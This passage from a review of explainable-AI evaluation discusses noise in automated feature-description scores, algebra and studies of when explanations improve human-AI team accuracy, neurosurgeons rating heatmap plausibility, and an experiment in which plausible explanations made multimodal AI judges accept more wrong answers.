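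They tested four scores. Simulation compares predicted and actual activity word by word. Detection tests whether the description can separate texts that activate the feature from those that do not, and fuzzing does the same for marked words within a text. Purity measures whether the most strongly activating texts contain the described concept. The table shows the percentage of variation from each source, first for the model Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

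| Score | Text collection | Sample | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The explainer never accounted for more than 11%. The text collection accounted for 23% to 60%, and the sample for 8% to 63%. Fuzzing on Apertus-8B depended mostly on wording, even though the paraphrases were meant to have the same meaning.

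The explainer's share of the variation would probably be larger in a test with more varied explainers, because the study compared only two, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which have similar abilities. Some of the variation between text collections may also be genuine, since one collection was computer code and a feature can respond to different things in code and in prose. Neither point applies to the variation between random samples. For one feature, five samples led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

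On Pythia-160M, changing the explainer moved the average simulation score from 0.740 to 0.753, while changing only the sample moved it between −0.12 and 0.52. If two papers test rival explainers on different samples, the difference between their scores may be almost useless for comparing the explainers.

Researchers should therefore give every explainer the same features, texts, samples and scoring model, and repeat the comparison with several samples. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend checking whether each feature's score stays similar across samples. Li and colleagues compared their explainers on the same features, so their ranking is less affected by this problem. But their score of 45.1 cannot be compared with scores from papers that used different texts or a different scoring model.

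## Does better human performance show that the explanation is good?

People use explanations to make decisions, such as whether to accept a diagnosis, so usefulness is itself a goal of explainability. Researchers often test it by measuring how many answers people get right with an AI system's help. But people who follow a more accurate model also get more answers right, whatever explanation comes with its predictions.

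### The same predictions without the explanation

Suppose a doctor sees a model's prediction with an explanation, then either accepts the prediction or rejects it and decides alone. Let m be the model's accuracy and h the doctor's accuracy alone. Let a₁ be the share of right predictions that she accepts and a₀ the share of wrong ones. The accuracy of the team is:

t = m·a₁ + h·[m(1 − a₁) + (1 − m)(1 − a₀)]

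The first term counts the correct predictions she accepts. The second covers the cases she decides herself, where she is right at her usual rate. The table shows three teams with h = 0.7.

| Team | Model accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, uninformative explanation | 0.80 | 90% | 90% | 0.790 |
| Original model, informative explanation | 0.80 | 90% | 30% | 0.874 |
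| Better model, uninformative explanation | 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 0.880 |

The team with the better model does best, even though its explanation doesn't help the doctor spot errors. Researchers therefore need a control group that sees the same predictions without the explanation. If doctors with the better model scored 0.88 in both groups, the explanation didn't improve their score. A comparison with doctors working alone would have shown an 18-point gain, all of it from the predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues held the predictions fixed in their apartment-price experiments.

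### Two theorems about teams

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses this formula to work out when a person and a model together can outperform either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Jin, Li and Hamarneh assume that people accept a prediction more often when its explanation is more plausible.

Their first theorem covers explanations that are equally plausible for right and wrong predictions. The doctor then accepts the same share, a, of both, and the formula becomes:

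t = a·m + (1 − a)·h

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. In the first row of the table, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79, slightly worse than the model alone.

The second theorem gives the conditions for beating both. Rearranging the original formula gives:

t = h + m(1 − h)·a₁ − h(1 − m)·a₀

Accepting a right prediction helps only if the doctor would have been wrong, and accepting a wrong one hurts only if she would have been right. If the doctor is at least as accurate as the model, the team has to beat h, which requires:

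a₁ > [h(1 − m) / m(1 − h)] · a₀

If the model is more accurate, the team has to beat m, which requires:

a₁ > [h(1 − m) / m(1 − h)] · a₀ + (m − h) / m(1 − h)

With m = 0.8 and h = 0.7, the second condition is a₁ > 0.583·a₀ + 0.417. To meet it, a doctor who accepts 90% of right predictions must accept fewer than 83% of wrong ones. In the second row of the table she accepts only 30% of wrong ones, and the team's accuracy is 0.874.

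The requirement gets stricter as the model improves. With a 95% accurate model, the same doctor would have to accept fewer than 19% of its wrong predictions. A team may therefore fail to beat its model because the model is very accurate, even if the explanation is informative.

Under either condition, people must accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues infer that average plausibility must also be higher for right predictions. That usually follows, but not always. Suppose a doctor accepts a prediction whenever she rates the plausibility of its explanation above 5. If she gives a 6 to every right prediction's explanation, a 10 to 70% of the wrong ones and a 0 to the rest, she accepts all of the right predictions and only 70% of the wrong ones, yet the average rating is 6 for right predictions and 7 for wrong ones.

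### What the proofs assume

The proofs treat every case as equally hard for the doctor, so she is right with probability h whether or not the model is right. The first theorem can fail without this assumption.

Suppose the doctor finds half the scans easy and half hard, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Her average is still 70%. The model gets 80% of each half right. If she finds the explanations convincing only on the hard scans, she accepts the model's predictions there and decides the easy scans herself. She then accepts half of the model's right predictions and half of its wrong ones, so her acceptance is unrelated to its correctness. Yet the team's accuracy is (0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875, higher than the doctor's or the model's alone. The deduction is sound when all cases are equally hard, but the claim that such a team "can never" beat both is too strong.

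The assumption can also make explanations look more useful than they are. Doctors and models may struggle with the same scans. If the doctor is right on 80% of the scans that the model gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong, her overall accuracy is still 70%. Team accuracy with the informative explanation is then 0.826 instead of 0.874, because when she rejects a wrong answer from the model, her own answer is often wrong too.

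Jin and colleagues admit other simplifications. A real doctor may treat the AI as a second opinion instead of accepting or rejecting its prediction, and seeing that prediction may change her judgement. They also consider only accuracy, which counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. Their simulations, with 2,000 cases per trial, agreed with the theorems. But the simulated people either accepted the AI's prediction or decided alone, as the theorems assume, so the simulations check the algebra and don't test how doctors behave.

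### When persuasion looks like help

Even a gain over the control group doesn't prove that an explanation is informative. Suppose an explanation gives doctors no information about the model's errors but makes them more willing to accept its predictions, raising acceptance from 50% to 90% for right and wrong ones alike. If doctors are right 70% of the time when they reject a prediction and decide for themselves, the team's accuracy rises from 75% to 79% with a model that is 80% accurate, but falls from 65% to 61% with one that is 60% accurate.

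In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues observed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, people can do better simply by accepting every recommendation. The researchers therefore tested an AI about as accurate as the participants, on two sets of reviews and a set of law-school admission questions. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

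Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that is 90% accurate. If a more plausible explainer leads doctors to accept the model's predictions in another 5% of cases, they will accept wrong predictions in 0.5% of cases. The example leaves out the other 4.5%, where the predictions are right. If those doctors are 70% accurate alone, the change makes the team one percentage point more accurate. Jin and colleagues would reply that the hospital could get at least as much accuracy by using the model alone, and that honesty and the user's autonomy are preconditions for better performance and shouldn't be traded for it.

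Others are more willing to judge explanations by their results. A blog post, *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), criticizes the field but concedes that even meaningless explanations may have value if they improve human decisions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that people may benefit more from an explanation that makes sense in their situation than from full algorithmic detail. Participants in its research wanted concrete examples related to the care they provided, and none asked how the algorithm worked. But what people ask for may differ from what helps them, and the paper acknowledges that such explanations can be inaccurate or invented.

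*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues, by contrast, that developers who pursue plausibility may be working against their users' interests, because a plausible explanation can make even a wrong prediction convincing. The paper considers this an ethical issue.

People might even perform better without an explanation. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse an economic model in which a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic AI. The AI may have noticed something she missed, or it may have interpreted the same finding differently. If she can't see its reasons, she can attribute part of the disagreement to something she missed, and may be more willing to change her mind. This effect is stronger for doctors who are poor at detecting abnormalities. When doctors worry about their careers, an uninterpretable AI can also make diagnoses more accurate. The result is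 theoretical, but it means a perfectly faithful explanation could lower a team's accuracy.

### Neurosurgeons and plausible heatmaps

Jin and colleagues used data from 35 neurosurgeons to test whether plausibility affects acceptance. Each neurosurgeon graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. An AI that was 88% accurate suggested a grade for each scan, with a heatmap as its explanation. The neurosurgeons rated each heatmap's plausibility from 0 to 10.

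| Final decision | Number of decisions | Average plausibility | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Disagreed with the AI | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

In a random pair of decisions, one where the neurosurgeon agreed with the AI and one where they didn't, the heatmap was rated higher in the agreeing case about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. After adjusting for how hard each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimate that neurosurgeons would agree with the AI 94% of the time if the heatmap were rated above 5, and 77% of the time otherwise. They interpret this 17-point gap as the effect of plausibility.

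The causation could run the other way, because a neurosurgeon who already agrees with a diagnosis may find its explanation more convincing. Adjusting for the scan's difficulty doesn't rule this out. A better test would randomly assign neurosurgeons to see either a more plausible or a less plausible heatmap for the same prediction.

Jin and colleagues admit that agreement isn't the same as acceptance. There were only two possible grades, so a neurosurgeon who ignored the AI would still often agree with it. Their significance test also treats the 744 decisions as independent, although each neurosurgeon made many of them.

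The same study compared the AI's predictions alone with predictions plus heatmaps, which is the control needed to claim that an explanation is useful. Seeing the predictions made the neurosurgeons more accurate, but adding the heatmaps made no further detectable difference.

### Plausible accounts of wrong predictions

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction is wrong. To count such explanations, they returned to the 16 explainers in their localization comparison and used each heatmap's localization score as its plausibility. A heatmap counted as misleading if:

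plausibility − probability the network gave to the true grade > 0.75

Explainers with higher average plausibility tended to produce more misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84). Choosing an explainer by its localization score would therefore tend to favor one that makes wrong predictions look convincing.

Part of this correlation follows from the definition of a misleading heatmap. Suppose one explainer puts nearly all its important features inside the tumour on 10% of scans and another does so on 40%, regardless of whether the network is correct. If the network gives the true grade almost no probability on 5% of scans, about 0.5% of the first explainer's heatmaps and 2% of the second's will be misleading. The second explainer will also produce four times as many plausible heatmaps for correct predictions. The correlation therefore shows that choosing an explainer by average plausibility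 is risky, but it doesn't show which explainer is better at revealing errors.

A misleading heatmap may also be faithful. If a network relies on the tumour but still gives it the wrong grade, an accurate heatmap will be bright on the tumour. More faithful explainers wouldn't remove such cases.

The 16 explainers also differed in faithfulness, which might have affected the result. Jin and colleagues report the same tendency among the five explainers with similar, relatively high faithfulness scores, but five are too few for a statistical test.

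### Using plausibility as an intermediate measure

Jin and colleagues still accept plausibility as an intermediate measure, to check whether it falls when a prediction is wrong. Suppose two explainers describe the same X-ray classifier, which is 80% accurate:

| Explainer | Plausibility when the prediction is right | Plausibility when it is wrong | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
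| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

An ordinary localization benchmark would prefer A. For a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a prediction, B is more promising.

Researchers who want to detect bias can make a similar comparison using a known bias. They might train one classifier to use the hospital marker and another to use the lesion, then check whether the explanations are less plausible for the first. Explanations of correct predictions matter in this test too, because a biased classifier can predict correctly by relying on the marker.

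How much explanations differ between right and wrong predictions still depends on the model. If a classifier makes most of its mistakes while relying on the lesion, a faithful explainer can't produce very different explanations for its right and wrong predictions. Researchers should therefore compare explainers on the same model, then test whether people notice the difference and change their decisions.

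### Fourteen AI judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same-answer control on AI systems instead of people. They tested 14 models that can process both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. They kept all three the same and changed only the explanation.

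The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. GPT-5.4 mini, which was also one of the 14 judges, wrote the answers and explanations. The table shows the judges' average rejection rates.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
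| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues separated this shift from the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and found no clear average change in that ability. This resembles the situation in Jin and colleagues' first theorem, where an explanation changes how often people accept predictions but doesn't help them find the errors.

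The problem is hard to see in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. If 80% of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, plain justifications would have raised overall accuracy from 69.8% to 75.9%.

Two controls suggest that the explanations' content mattered. Empty explanations made the judges slightly less likely to accept answers, and explanations taken from other questions made them much less likely to. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation and 10% of the time with an empty one.

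Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques and found that those with more persuasive wording did not mislead the judges more. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the question first, gave limited or inconsistent protection.

With explanations, the eight open-source judge models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. The experiment doesn't show that people would react the same way. It also didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to the model that wrote them, so it can't show whether faithful explanations would mislead judges less.

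### The value an explanation could add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) uses decision theory to separate information from persuasion. It proposes calculating the largest improvement that an explanation could give an ideal decision-maker on a particular task.

The original X-ray team illustrates the idea. The model is 80% accurate, the doctor is 70% accurate alone, and every case is equally hard for her. Without an explanation, the best policy is to accept every prediction, which gives 0.80. Now suppose the explanation looks implausible for 10% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones:

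| Explanation | Right predictions, out of 100 cases | Wrong predictions, out of 100 cases | Model's accuracy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 72 | 6 | 92% | Accept |
| Implausible | 8 | 14 | 36% | Decide alone |

The best policy now gives 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.7 = 0.874, so the explanation could add at most 0.074. Suppose real doctors score 0.79 with the predictions alone and 0.832 with the explanation. They gain 0.042 but remain 0.042 below the best possible result. Training them to act on implausible explanations might close that gap without any change to the explainer.

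An explanation that is equally plausible for right and wrong predictions cannot improve an ideal decision-maker's performance. It could still raise real doctors' accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79 by persuading them to accept more predictions. Such a gain suggests that the explanation persuaded the doctors without giving them useful information.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between how often people follow an AI's recommendations and how well people can tell one case from another.

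The calculation depends on what the decision-maker already knows. An explainer computes its output from the model and the input, so someone who knew both perfectly and could do all the computation themselves would learn nothing from the explanation. Researchers must therefore specify what information the ideal decision-maker has without the explanation. The possible improvement also depends on the model, since no explanation can improve decisions based on a model that is always right.
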